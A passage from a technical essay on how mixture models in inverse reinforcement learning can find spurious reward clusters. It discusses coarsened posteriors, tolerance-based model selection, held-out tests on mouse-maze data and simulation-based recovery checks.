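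A second outcome makes a single population harder to defend. Suppose unemployment has the same 10% and 50% rates and, within each group, is unrelated to dropping out. Among people with a rate of change of about 1.7, half belong to each group, so each outcome affects 30% of them. If the outcomes were unrelated among these people, both would affect 9%. Under the two-group model the figure is 13%, because someone who dropped out is more likely to belong to the fast group. Explaining this with one population requires another hidden cause that links the two outcomes among people who change at the same rate. That is possible, but each added hidden cause makes the explanation more contrived. Muthén's argument is therefore weak unless several outside variables point to the same classes.

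In practice, even a rich set of predictors may not show whether the classes are real. Sterba and Bauer (2014), in *Predictions of Individual Change Recovered With Latent Class or Random Coefficient Growth*, compared two models of how personal characteristics predict growth. One sorts people into classes, and the other lets starting levels and rates of change vary continuously. The models' coefficients are not comparable, so Sterba and Bauer compared the growth curves that each model predicts for people with given characteristics. They simulated data from each model and arranged the comparison so that neither had an advantage. Apart from modest differences in efficiency, both models recovered the relationships about equally well, whichever had generated the data.

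This is because the class model predicts a person's curve by averaging the class curves, weighted by the person's probability of belonging to each class. As a characteristic such as family income changes, the weights shift and the predicted curve moves smoothly from one class's curve towards another's. The continuous model can also approximate the classes if it includes enough squared terms and interactions. Sterba and Bauer also cite earlier work in which criteria for telling classes from continuous variation succeeded only under fairly narrow conditions.

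These results fit a more modest reading of the classes, which Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) discuss. Each class is a point that helps approximate a continuous distribution, somewhat like a bar in a histogram. Its position is the class average, and its height is the class's share of the population. Asking how many classes really exist then makes no more sense than asking how many bars a histogram really has. But they note that researchers often want to treat the classes as literal subpopulations.

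A demonstrator mixture may likewise predict well even if its reward clusters are only convenient points along a continuous range of patience or noise. Better evidence has to come from situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. A psychologist may have to measure a suspected cause of the classes directly, or intervene on it, but in IRL the analyst can often change the environment, for instance by moving the far prize closer.

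### Forgiving a stated amount of misfit

Another response is to decide how much misfit to forgive and then ask how many clusters are still needed.

The coarsened posterior in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* starts from the idea that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. Ordinary Bayesian inference asks which parameter values would make the model produce exactly the recorded data. The coarsened version asks which would make it produce data close to them. Miller and Dunson measure closeness by relative entropy, the average loss in log-likelihood from describing data with the wrong distribution. They treat the amount of corruption as unknown, with an exponential prior whose mean is 1/α, so a small α forgives more. To a good approximation, the result is the ordinary posterior with each observation's likelihood raised to a power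 below 1:

coarsened posterior ∝ prior × Π p(x_i | θ)^ζ, where ζ = 1/(1 + n/α).

Each observation then counts as a fraction ζ of an observation, so the effective sample size is nζ. With α = 100, a sample of 10,000 counts as about 99 observations, and no sample can count as more than 100. The evidence for an extra component therefore levels off as the sample grows, and the penalty for adding the component can still offset it.

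Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. To tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the proportion of heads, they set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If 51% of the recorded tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects a fair coin, while the coarsened one still favours it. If 56% are heads, both reject it when the sample is large enough.

In Miller and Dunson's example with two skewed groups, the coarsened posterior with α = 100 still strongly supported two components when the sample reached 10,000. They also fitted the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster. With α between about 100 and 500, the components matched the three or four large groups visible in a histogram, whereas the ordinary posterior split those groups into many small ones. *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors* (2026) applies the technique to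 patterns of mutations in DNA, where the number of patterns is also unknown.

The same arithmetic applies to reward clusters. In the earlier example with six features, a spurious cluster's improvement to the fit easily outweighed its penalty at 10,000 trajectories. With α = 100, that improvement would count for only about 5 units against a penalty of about 16, so coarsening would remove the cluster. But a real cluster, for a small group of demonstrators who want something different, might improve the fit by just as little. Coarsening would remove that cluster too, because its effect depends only on the size of the misfit.

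### When the misfit is uneven

A single tolerance for the whole mixture can fail when some groups fit the model much worse than others. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* shows this with two groups of equal size and 10,000 observations. When both groups were strongly skewed, the coarsened posterior found two clusters. When one was strongly skewed and the other only mildly, it used extra components for the strongly skewed group. It also added a component in all three tests in which one group held 95% of the data, even though the researchers set α by the procedure that Miller and Dunson recommend.

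The structurally aware method judges each cluster separately. For every candidate number of clusters K, the analyst fits the mixture, assigns each observation to a cluster, and estimates D_k, the discrepancy between the observations in cluster k and the distribution that the model gives for that cluster. The method then chooses the K with the smallest loss:

loss(K) = Σ n_k × max(0, D_k − ρ) + λK, where n_k is the number of observations in cluster k.

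The tolerance ρ is the largest discrepancy the analyst will accept in any one cluster. A cluster within the tolerance adds nothing to the sum, so splitting it would only increase the loss by λ, a small penalty that favours the smallest adequate number of clusters. A cluster outside the tolerance adds an amount to the loss that grows as the data accumulate. This method found two clusters in all the tests above. It took about a minute per test, compared with 140 minutes for the coarsened posterior, which requires a separate fit for each value of α considered.

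The choice of the tolerance ρ matters a great deal. The researchers tested one way of setting it on 12 datasets of blood cell measurements that experts had already sorted by hand. On the first six, they looked for the ρ that best reproduced the experts' groups, and a value of about 1.16 worked best for all six. On the other six, the method scored an average of 0.91 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The coarsened posterior had the same average, so the method's advantages on these data were speed and a more stable tolerance. Without labelled data, the researchers suggest plotting the loss against ρ for each number of clusters K and choosing the K that first stays best over a wide range of ρ. The user must judge what counts as wide.

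The method also needs the true groups to be far enough apart. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) formalize this requirement in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*. They call a method robustly consistent if, given enough data, it finds the true number of groups under two conditions. The tolerance must match the worst misfit of any group at the true number, and every model with fewer groups must miss the data by more than a stated gap, which depends on that tolerance. If three groups would describe four real ones almost as well, no method of this kind can be expected to find the fourth. Li and colleagues prove that a revised version of the method is robustly consistent for mixtures. Its loss leaves out the cluster size n_k, so a badly fitting small cluster counts as much as a badly fitting large one.

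Li and colleagues also explain why the usual criteria fail here, much as Bauer and Curran did in their reply to Muthén. BIC and similar criteria favor models that predict well, and when the model is wrong, extra groups improve prediction. Someone who wants to discover real groups may have to accept a model that predicts slightly worse.

Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, offer a tolerance that is easier to interpret. They record the log-likelihood of each observation under each candidate model, estimate the average differences between models along with their uncertainty, and pick the simplest model whose fit is within the tolerance of the best. The tolerance is the share of the best model's improvement over a deliberately uninformative model that the analyst is willing to give up. Suppose a demonstrator's choices have an average log-likelihood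 of −100 if the model assumes random choice, −60 with eight reward clusters and −62 with three. Three clusters achieve 38 of the 40 units of improvement, so an analyst willing to give up 5% would accept them. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of tolerances, which seems wise because the tolerance can change how many clusters are accepted.

### What these methods would need for trajectories

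All of these methods treat the data as separate observations, so an analyst using them in IRL first has to decide what counts as an observation. The simplest choice is each demonstrator's complete record, because different demonstrators usually act independently. The method of Choi and colleagues then applies fairly directly, with random choice as the uninformative model.

Coarsening can also work at the level of single actions. Miller and Dunson give a version for time series that raises the probability of each step, given the steps before it, to the power ζ. In a test on 10,000 points from a process with a small disturbance that the model could not represent, this version favoured the correct model for any α between about 100 and 1,200. But the derivation assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout the recording, which isn't true of people who are learning or getting tired.

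The fitting algorithm would also have to change. Choi and Kim's sampler moves one trajectory at a time between clusters, which doesn't work in the usual way once the likelihood of the whole mixture is raised to a power. Miller and Dunson instead cap the number of components and sample their weights and parameters directly. An IRL version would have to compute the probability of every trajectory under every cluster, and repeat the fit for each value of α.

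The hard part of structurally aware selection is estimating D_k. General estimators of relative entropy need far too much data when each observation has many dimensions, as a trajectory does. If there are only a few states and actions, the analyst could instead compare how often a cluster's members take each action in each state with the frequencies that the Boltzmann model predicts. But with four actions and ten visits to each state, chance alone produces an average discrepancy of about 0.15 per choice, so the tolerance must allow for it. Pooled frequencies can also hide disagreement within a cluster. If half the members always turn left and half always turn right, their pooled frequencies match a model in which everyone chooses between left and right at random.

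Setting ρ would require cases where the right answer is known, as with the hand-sorted blood cells. The analyst could ask some participants to pursue an assigned goal, such as collecting as many coins as possible, and measure how far their behaviour departs from the Boltzmann model with that reward. Those departures would give a rough idea of how much misfit to expect when the goal is known.

No tolerance solves the problem of patience, however. At a four-step delay, a model with the right rewards but γ = 0.9 predicts that the impatient person from the earlier example will choose the far prize 83% of the time, but the true figure is 29%. This gives a very large relative entropy of about 0.70 per choice. A tolerance wide enough to allow this error would also allow the identical choices of a patient person who really does value the far prize less. The behaviour model should instead account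 for an error of this size, with a discount factor that can vary between demonstrators.

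## Mice in a labyrinth: what prediction of held-out behaviour shows

Researchers who use IRL to study animals often score their models on behaviour left out of the fit, then use the scores to choose between models and to support claims about what the animals want. They have fitted four successive models to recordings of mice in the same maze, so we can examine in some detail how well the scores support those choices and claims.

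In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let each mouse move freely between its cage and a dark maze for seven hours. The maze forks like a tree, with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, which makes 127 nodes. Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day. For them, one dead end held a port that gave a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. After about ten drops, these mice could usually find their way to the port efficiently. Another ten mice had water in the cage and none in the maze.

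Rosenberg and colleagues classed direct walks to the port as one activity, direct walks to the exit as another, and everything else as exploring. The thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring.

### Four models of changing goals

In the four IRL models, a cluster is a stretch of time within one animal's night, not a type of animal. The researchers call it an intention or a mode. A mouse may seek water, then explore, then go home. Rosenberg and colleagues found very little variation between mice in how they divided their time. As with clusters of people, an intention with its own reward function may be a real goal, or it may make up for an error in the behaviour model.

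Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), let the reward change smoothly. In their model, DIRL, the reward of node s at time t is:

r_t(s) = Σ w_k,t × u_k(s), where u_k is a fixed map of values over the maze and w_k,t is that map's weight at time t.

In DIRL, the weights drift in small random steps, so several goals can be active at once. Ashwood and colleagues fitted DIRL to 160 short trajectories from the thirsty mice and held out another 40. They found a water map, which mattered most at the start of a trajectory, and a home map, which became dominant later. When they allowed a third map, it only repeated the water map.

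Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, replaced the drift with sudden switches. In their model, HIQL, a mouse has one intention at a time, and the chance of changing to another depends only on the current one. They chose two intentions for the thirsty mice, "thirsty" and "tired", because that number gave the best BIC. They preferred setting the number themselves to inferring it with a Dirichlet process mixture, partly because such mixtures often create redundant states and switch rapidly among them.

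Both studies used trajectories that Ashwood and colleagues had selected for their similarity. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead cut the thirsty mice's long recordings into 238 segments of 500 steps. In their model, SWIRL, the chance of switching modes depends on where the mouse is, and the reward depends on where it has just been. Making the reward depend on recent locations suits the water port, which stays dry for 90 seconds after each drop. With SWIRL, they found three modes, which were water, home and explore. In the explore mode, the reward for a mouse already at the port was higher for leaving (1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for staying (0.4).

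SWIRL needs a lot of computation if the reward depends on many earlier locations, because two locations already give 127 × 127 combinations. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid this with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the trajectory and assigns a probability to each intention at every step. Their model, PRISM, found the same three intentions as SWIRL.

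### What the scores support

Sheng and colleagues evaluated PRISM on the 238 segments with five-fold cross-validation. They fitted the model to four fifths of the segments and scored it on the rest, repeating this until every segment had been tested. With three intentions, PRISM's test log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step in natural logarithms, which seems likely from their size, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL about 48%.

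The score also rose with the number of intentions, K:

| K | Test log-likelihood | Gain over the previous K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | |
| 2 | −0.760 | 0.110 |
| 3 | −0.646 | 0.114 |
| 4 | −0.587 | 0.059 |
| 5 | −0.546 | 0.041 |
| 6 | −0.521 | 0.024 |

The score is still rising at K = 6, but the gains shrink from K = 4, which Sheng and colleagues describe as a plateau. They chose K = 3 partly because of this flattening and partly because the task has two obvious goals, water and home, and exploration accounts for the rest. K = 3 also matched SWIRL's main results. In a second dataset, of people steering a robot arm, the score rose from K = 2 to K = 6 without levelling off. They reported four intentions there because the segments became too brief to interpret with five or more.

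These choices are sensible for describing behaviour, but they mean the held-out score did not determine the number of goals. Sheng and colleagues warn that adding intentions beyond the true number breaks trajectories into fragments that nobody can name, even as the score improves. Ke and colleagues met the same problem and kept three modes, because a fourth mainly split "explore" into two modes with similar reward maps.

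Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain the rise, because at K = 6 PRISM scored only 0.009 better on its training data than on the test data. The extra intentions evidently capture patterns that recur across segments, but those patterns are not necessarily goals.

For example, the mice tended to alternate left and right turns. The Boltzmann model cannot represent this with a single reward function if the state is only the current node. Suppose a mouse reaches many similar junctions, turns left half the time overall, and alternates 75% of the time. A single reward function can do no better than 50/50, for an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per turn. The score improves to −0.56 if there are two intentions, one giving left a 75% probability and the other giving right a 75% probability, and a network with a memory of the last turn chooses between them. That gain of 0.13 comes entirely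 from a turning habit and is about as large as PRISM's gain from a third intention.

Nobody has shown that PRISM's intentions arise this way, but habits matter in this maze. Rosenberg and colleagues predicted the mice's turns during exploration with a model that contains no rewards, only the probability of each turn given the last few locations, about four on average. It left 1.24 bits of uncertainty per junction, compared with 1.59 for random choice among three directions. This figure isn't directly comparable with PRISM's score, which also covers dead ends and direct walks. A reward-free model scored on the same segments as PRISM would be a useful baseline, but the labyrinth comparisons use only other IRL models and random choice.

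The size of PRISM's lead is also uncertain for two reasons. First, Sheng and colleagues compared it with the version of SWIRL that uses the current and previous location, although Ke and colleagues had found that versions with three or four locations scored higher. Second, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse is taking as well as its location, and the paper gives no formula for the test score. If Sheng and colleagues used the network's output directly, the action being predicted helped to select the intention used to predict it. Suppose one intention goes left 90% of the time and another goes right 90% of the time. A network that receives the turn as input can pick the matching intention and score −0.11 per turn, even if the turns are unpredictable and a forecast made without seeing them would score −0.69. More intentions would then raise the score almost automatically.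 The penalties on rapid switching that Sheng and colleagues applied to the mouse data would reduce this effect but not eliminate it. SWIRL's published scores do not have this problem, because each action's probability depends only on earlier steps.

Sheng and colleagues say their results suggest that animals and artificial agents switch between discrete goals. The results do suggest that one fixed reward function is too simple under this behaviour model. They provide little evidence on whether the goals are discrete, because none of the models compared with PRISM on the mouse data had smoothly varying goals. Zhu and colleagues did make that comparison, and HIQL predicted the selected trajectories better than DIRL. But in their simulations, HIQL also outperformed DIRL when both had a single fixed reward, which they attribute to HIQL's better method of solving for the reward. That method may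 also explain some of HIQL's advantage on the mouse data.

The three intentions are not equally believable. The water intention has support beyond the score. When Ashwood and colleagues fitted DIRL to the mice that had water in their cages and no port in the maze, the inferred reward at the port's location was about the same as at an average node. "Explore" is the least believable. The mice walk to water and home almost deterministically, and their exploration looks random by comparison. SWIRL gives all modes the same temperature, but Ke and colleagues found that lower temperatures worked better for some modes than for others, so a separate "explore" mode may partly represent noisier behaviour. The exploration isn't only noise, since the mice covered the maze nearly twice as efficiently as a random walker, but a simulated walker with just four turning biases and no goal reached about 87%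 of the mice's efficiency.

### When the same mouse is in the fit and the test

The 238 segments come from ten mice, or about 24 each. Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both describe dividing the data by segment, but neither group says whether it kept each mouse's segments together. If they assigned segments at random, a typical test segment had about 18 others from the same mouse in the data used for fitting.

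Information about the mouse's habits and the time of night can then leak into the test. Suppose one mouse keeps returning to a particular dead end, and the model fits an extra intention to this habit. That intention will improve predictions for the mouse's held-out segments, although it would be useless for any other mouse. The time of night can leak because each segment covers roughly a quarter of an hour of activity in the maze, and the segments just before and after it may be in the training data, with the mouse at the same stage of learning.

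The first leak is probably small here, since the mice's turning biases differed by less than 0.03 between animals. It would be larger for people, who vary more, and it matters most when the clusters are supposed to be types of people. A study could easily avoid it by keeping all of an animal's data in one fold, with two of the ten mice in each of five folds. The strength of the evidence would then depend on the number of mice, not the number of segments. If two models were equally good, one or the other would still win on at least eight of the ten mice about 11% of the time.

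Choosing a model by its test score leaks test information in a different way. For each model, Zhu and colleagues ran the fit from ten random starting points and kept the one that scored best on the test data. When runs differ only by chance, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Ashwood and colleagues likewise chose quantities such as the discount factor by the score on held-out trajectories. A third set of data, not used until the end, would give an unbiased score.

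### From unseen segments to new demonstrators

Held-out tests differ in how much the model already has to go on. In rising order of severity, the analyst can ask a model to predict:

1. Unseen segments from demonstrators who are also in the fit. The model may have learned their habits.
2. The second half of a new demonstrator's record, given the first half. The model can use the first half to work out which cluster the demonstrator belongs to, but the clusters themselves must come from other people or animals.
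3. The whole record of a new demonstrator. The model must also have the right proportions of each cluster, because it starts without any clue to membership.
4. The behaviour of known demonstrators in a changed environment. The inferred rewards must now produce the right behaviour under conditions that the fit did not cover.

For a Dirichlet process mixture fitted to M demonstrators, the probability of a new demonstrator's record x follows from the rule for joining clusters:

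p(x | data) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s [ α/(α + M) × ∫ p(x | r) p(r) dr + Σ_k n_k/(α + M) × p(x | r_k) ]

Here S is the number of posterior draws, n_k is the number of demonstrators in cluster k, and r_k is that cluster's reward function. Both n_k and r_k change from draw to draw, and so does α if it has a prior. The integral term covers the case where the new demonstrator belongs to none of the existing clusters, and it averages the likelihood over reward functions drawn from the prior, p(r). The analyst takes the logarithm only after averaging over the draws.

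If x contains several trajectories from one person, the analyst must multiply the trajectories' probabilities within each cluster before summing over clusters. Otherwise the model can assign each of that person's trajectories to a different cluster, as Choi and Kim's model does.

Suppose eleven demonstrators form clusters of eight and three, with α = 1. Each half of a new demonstrator's record has a log-likelihood of −30 under the larger cluster's reward and −25 under the smaller one's, and the integral is negligible. The new demonstrator initially has a 3/12 probability of belonging to the smaller cluster, so the first half scores −26.4. That half raises the probability to about 98%, and the second half scores −25.0. The whole record therefore scores about 1.4 lower than it would if the right cluster were known from the start. With long records this difference is a tiny part of the total,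 so the score depends mostly on whether some cluster fits the new demonstrator well. It is a weak test of the clusters' proportions unless there are many new demonstrators.

### Posterior predictive checks on held-out data

A better score shows only that one model predicts better than another, and both may be poor. A posterior predictive check can reveal this, but it uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. A flexible model adjusts to the data it is fitted to, so its simulations can resemble those data even when the model is wrong.

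Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, avoid using the same data twice by splitting the data into two parts, y_obs and y_new. The analyst fits the model to y_obs and simulates replicates as usual, but compares them with y_new. The p-value is the share of replicates in which the test statistic is at least as large as in y_new.

In one of their examples, a regression has 100 coefficients but only 50 observations. Five of the true coefficients are large and most of the others are close to zero. The test statistic is the average squared error relative to the variance the model predicts. When the prior lets the coefficients vary widely, the model overfits the 50 observations, so its errors on them look typical and it passes the ordinary check. On new data, its errors are much larger than those in the replicates, so it fails the holdout check.

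Moran and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of statistics and enough data, the holdout p-value is evenly spread between 0 and 1 when the model is correct. A test that rejects models with p-values below 0.05 therefore rejects a correct model about 5% of the time. Other researchers had proposed adjusting ordinary p-values to have this property. Moran and colleagues show that this adjustment corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't restore the power to detect a wrong model. However, their own method leaves less data for fitting the model.

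For demonstrators, the fitted and held-out parts should contain different people or animals, since the method assumes that y_new is an independent draw from the population. Neighbouring segments from one mouse are not independent. Suppose a mixture gives each of eight mice its own reward cluster. It will probably pass an ordinary check that simulates the same eight mice. A holdout check would simulate two new mice and compare their behaviour, such as how often they revisit the same dead end, with that of two real mice left out of the fit. This could expose clusters that describe only individual mice, but with so few animals it would detect only a large discrepancy.

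### Why a changed environment is the harder test

A spurious cluster can pass all of these tests if the held-out behaviour comes from the same setting as the data used for fitting. For example, if the far prize is always four steps further on, a model may wrongly put impatient people in a cluster that values that prize less. This cluster predicts new people from the same population as well as the true explanation does, and it improves the score on unseen segments, second halves and new demonstrators. The same would be true of an intention that stands in for alternating turns, because all the mice alternate.

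These explanations can predict different behaviour when the environment changes. To test them, the analyst keeps each demonstrator's inferred reward, temperature and discount factor, substitutes the new environment's transition probabilities, recalculates the Q values, and scores the resulting action probabilities against what the demonstrator does. The model with a spurious cluster predicts poorly if the change affects whatever the cluster was compensating for.

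Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze by 180 degrees for four experienced mice without changing its layout or the position of the port. If the mice had been following scent marks or other cues on the maze, they should have gone to the dead end opposite the port. Three of the four went to the port first, and the fourth went there after one visit to the opposite end. This is good evidence against scent-following. But a model that represents the maze as connected nodes makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, so the experiment cannot test the inferred rewards.

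Opening a passage between two branches would be more useful. A mouse that wants water should start using the passage when it offers a shorter route, whereas a mouse that repeats a learned series of turns should keep to its old route. Moving the port would be harder to interpret because the IRL models attach value to nodes. They would predict that the mouse keeps visiting the old location unless the analyst first rewrote the reward in terms of water. In a wholly new maze, PRISM would also have no basis for predicting when a mouse will switch intentions, because its network learns a separate code for each node it was fitted to.

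In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned four maze layouts in turn. One layout was designed to distinguish mice that head in the direction of the goal from mice that use the maze's structure. An analyst could use these data to infer rewards from one layout and predict the same animals' routes in the next. But the mice took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience of each layout, so errors in predicting their early routes would reflect the mice's ignorance of the maze as well as any fault in the inferred rewards.

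Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, used a three-dimensional labyrinth that they could rearrange. Mice solved a complex route after only a few rewards, and modelling suggested that they had learned much of the layout before finding any reward. A fair test should therefore let the mice explore each new arrangement, perhaps for only a few hours, before scoring the predictions.

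## Simulated experts: refitting the mixture on data whose clusters are known

An analyst working with real recordings can't check the clusters against the true reward functions, because those are unknown. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the rewards, generates behaviour from them, fits the mixture and checks whether it recovers the right groups. Researchers mostly run such simulations to show that a new algorithm works, but they can also use them to measure how often it produces groups that don't exist.

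### Recovery when the rewards really differ

Choi and Kim first tested DPM-BIRL on a grid of 64 cells divided into 16 square blocks, with one reward feature per block. They created three random reward functions and generated 40-step trajectories from each. With a few trajectories per reward function, DPM-BIRL grouped the trajectories poorly and recovered the rewards about as well as a separate fit to every trajectory. With more trajectories, it did better than the separate fits.

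The second test used the driving simulator. One simulated driver liked to go fast in the left lane and another in the right lane, and both avoided collisions. A third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories. The table gives averages over ten such datasets. Agreement is 1 when the clusters match the drivers perfectly. Value lost is how much less true reward a driver would get by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

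| Method | Clusters found | Agreement | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit to each trajectory | | | 0.52 |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' algorithm, at most 3 clusters | 2.20 | 0.74 | 4.53 |
| The same algorithm, at most 6 clusters | 3.10 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior on rewards | 3.30 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior on rewards | 3.10 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

DPM-BIRL found an average of 3.30 clusters under the uniform prior (standard error 0.15) and 3.10 under the normal prior (standard error 0.10). We would see these figures if three of the ten datasets produced a fourth cluster under the uniform prior and one did under the normal prior, so DPM-BIRL probably found an extra cluster occasionally even though the three drivers were sharply different. By contrast, when the older algorithm was allowed at most three clusters (the correct number), it often got stuck in a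 poor solution that merged two drivers.

In a third test, four players with different styles each supplied three recordings of the game *Mario Bros*. DPM-BIRL found five clusters because it split the recordings of one player, who liked killing enemies and avoided coins. In both of this player's clusters, killing an enemy had the highest reward, 1.00, but the reward for a coin was −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. Choi and Kim count only one error, a coin collector's recording that was assigned to another player's cluster. But a researcher who didn't know which player made each recording could easily have reported a fifth type of player who minds coins less.

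*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) introduces CoMI-IRL, which reverses the usual order by grouping trajectories before learning rewards. It trains a neural network to summarise each trajectory as 32 numbers, so that similar movements get similar summaries. It then groups the summaries, without a preset number of groups, and learns a reward function for each group. The paper compares CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and rewards together and needs the number of groups in advance.

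Two of their tasks had six goals each. In Pusher, a simulated robot arm pushes a cylinder to a goal position, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. Agreement is again 1 for a perfect match, but here 0 is the level expected by chance. The task score measures how well a robot trained on the learned rewards performs, with 1 equal to the expert.

| Method | Groups | Pusher: agreement | Pusher: task score | Reacher: agreement | Reacher: task score |
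|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 3 (too few) | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 6 (correct) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 12 (too many) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| CoMI-IRL | 6 on Pusher, 12 on Reacher | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

On Pusher, Ess-InfoGAIL performed worse with too few groups, because each learned reward had to cover several goals, and with too many, because it still had to use every group. CoMI-IRL found exactly the right groups, though this was an easy case. A standard clustering method, given the correct number of groups, six, also found them perfectly from the raw trajectories.

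The Reacher result bears more directly on spurious clusters. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups for six targets because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. When Mone and colleagues kept only three targets in the data, it found six groups. The agreement score for the twelve groups was 0.63, and a perfect split of six equal groups into halves would score 0.625, so the clusters were almost certainly clean, with two for each target.

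Mone and colleagues count this as a success because they define a type of behaviour by the strategy as well as the task. The clusters are useful for controlling the robot's elbow, but a reader who took each one as a different goal would count twice as many goals as there were. Grouping by behaviour first makes this mistake more likely, because a difference in patience or noise also changes behaviour and could produce its own group before the method takes any reward into account.

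### The control that is missing

Neither study includes demonstrators who share one reward function but depart from the behaviour model in different ways. The Reacher experiment accidentally comes closest, because one goal produced two clusters. But both elbow positions are good ways to reach the target, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people differ in patience or in how many mistakes they make.

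Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) provide part of the control in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They varied the number of true reward functions from one to six, with 16 demonstrations of each, and found that fixing the number of clusters too low or too high made the learned behaviour worse. Their methods, which infer the number of clusters, were less sensitive to changes in the number of true rewards. However, they assume that every demonstration follows the best policy for its reward, so even the single-reward case lacks the kind of model error that creates spurious clusters. The number of clusters also depended on the concentration parameter α. With three true rewards, α between 0.5 and 1 gave the best results, and higher values produced more clusters.

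These experiments therefore measure something like the sensitivity of a medical test, which is how often it detects a disease that is present. They do not measure the false alarm rate, which here is how often the mixture finds two clusters when there is only one reward. The strength of the evidence from a positive result depends on both rates. Suppose a mixture always finds two clusters when there are two rewards, but also finds two in 90% of populations that share one reward and differ in patience. Finding two clusters then favours two rewards over one by only 1.1 to 1. If the false alarm rate were 5%, the ratio would be 20 to 1.

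An analyst can estimate such rates for a particular set of recordings by simulating similar data and refitting the mixture to it. This test has three versions, which differ in the model that generates the data.

### Refitting the mixture to its own simulations

The simplest version uses the fitted mixture itself:

1. Fit the mixture to the real recordings, and draw one set of clusters, memberships and rewards from the posterior.
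2. Simulate the same number of demonstrators from it, with as many trajectories each, of the same length and from the same starting states.
3. Fit the mixture to the simulated data with exactly the same settings, including the procedure that chooses K.
4. Record which clusters the new fit recovers, splits or merges.
5. Repeat with new draws.

In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) argue that simulation may be the only way to check directly whether a method recovers hidden quantities, since real data never reveal them. They suggest simulating with parameter values from a fit to the real data, because a method may work well for some values and badly for others.

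In the earlier two-prize example, the patient group chooses the far prize 83% of the time at a four-step delay, and the impatient group 29%. An ideal sorter that knew both percentages would misplace fewer than 1 person in 200 with 20 choices per person, but about 1 in 10 with five. If the simulated clusters often merge or split, the analyst should not trust the memberships in the real fit.

A good result is much less informative than a bad one. In the same example, data simulated from the standard mixture do contain two reward functions, so the refit finds two clusters and the test passes, even though the real group shares one reward. Gelman and colleagues make the general point that good results on a model's own data don't guarantee sensible results on real data, but that a model that does badly on its own data can't be expected to do well on real data.

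Simulation-based calibration is a related procedure for checking the computation. The analyst draws parameters from the prior instead of the posterior, simulates data, fits the model, and records the share of posterior draws that fall below the true value. Over many repetitions, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, explain that the method assumes the model is true, so an uneven spread points to a fault in the computation. When they deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, the shares were uneven, and a correction based on the simulations widened the posterior by a factor of about 3.1.

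This is a useful check on a Metropolis–Hastings sampler that might get stuck, but it cannot expose a spurious cluster because it doesn't use the real recordings. The analyst also has to choose quantities that don't depend on how the sampler numbers the clusters, such as the reward assigned to a particular trajectory, because "cluster 1" may refer to different groups in different draws.

The even spread is not guaranteed when the parameters come from the posterior, as in the refitting test above. Cai, Greengard and colleagues show that, in a simple normal model, even an exact computation can then look miscalibrated. If the parameters come from a very wide prior instead, the simulated data can be absurd. Gelman and colleagues mention simulated air pollution denser than a black hole. They suggest estimating a reasonable range of parameter values from the real data, widening it slightly, and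 using it as the prior for the calibration.

### Testing for one more cluster

The second test applies the bootstrap test from the growth-curve studies to reward clusters, starting from any number K. It is a parametric bootstrap, meaning that it draws artificial datasets from a model whose parameters come from the real data:

1. Fit mixtures with K and K + 1 clusters to the real recordings, and record the gain in log-likelihood.
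2. Simulate B datasets from the fitted K-cluster mixture.
3. Fit both mixtures to every simulated dataset and record each gain.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of simulated gains at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

With B = 500, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. A small p-value means that K clusters and the assumed behaviour model together rarely produce such a large gain.

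Suppose ten patient and ten impatient people share the same reward function and each make 20 choices at the four-step delay. A one-cluster mixture with γ fixed at 0.9 predicts that everyone chooses the far prize about 56% of the time. Adding a second cluster improves the log-likelihood by about 48 units, while chance alone would rarely improve it by more than a few. The test correctly rejects the one-cluster model, but the model's error is assuming that everyone has the same discount factor, much as the error in the growth-curve example was assuming that each class had a normal distribution.

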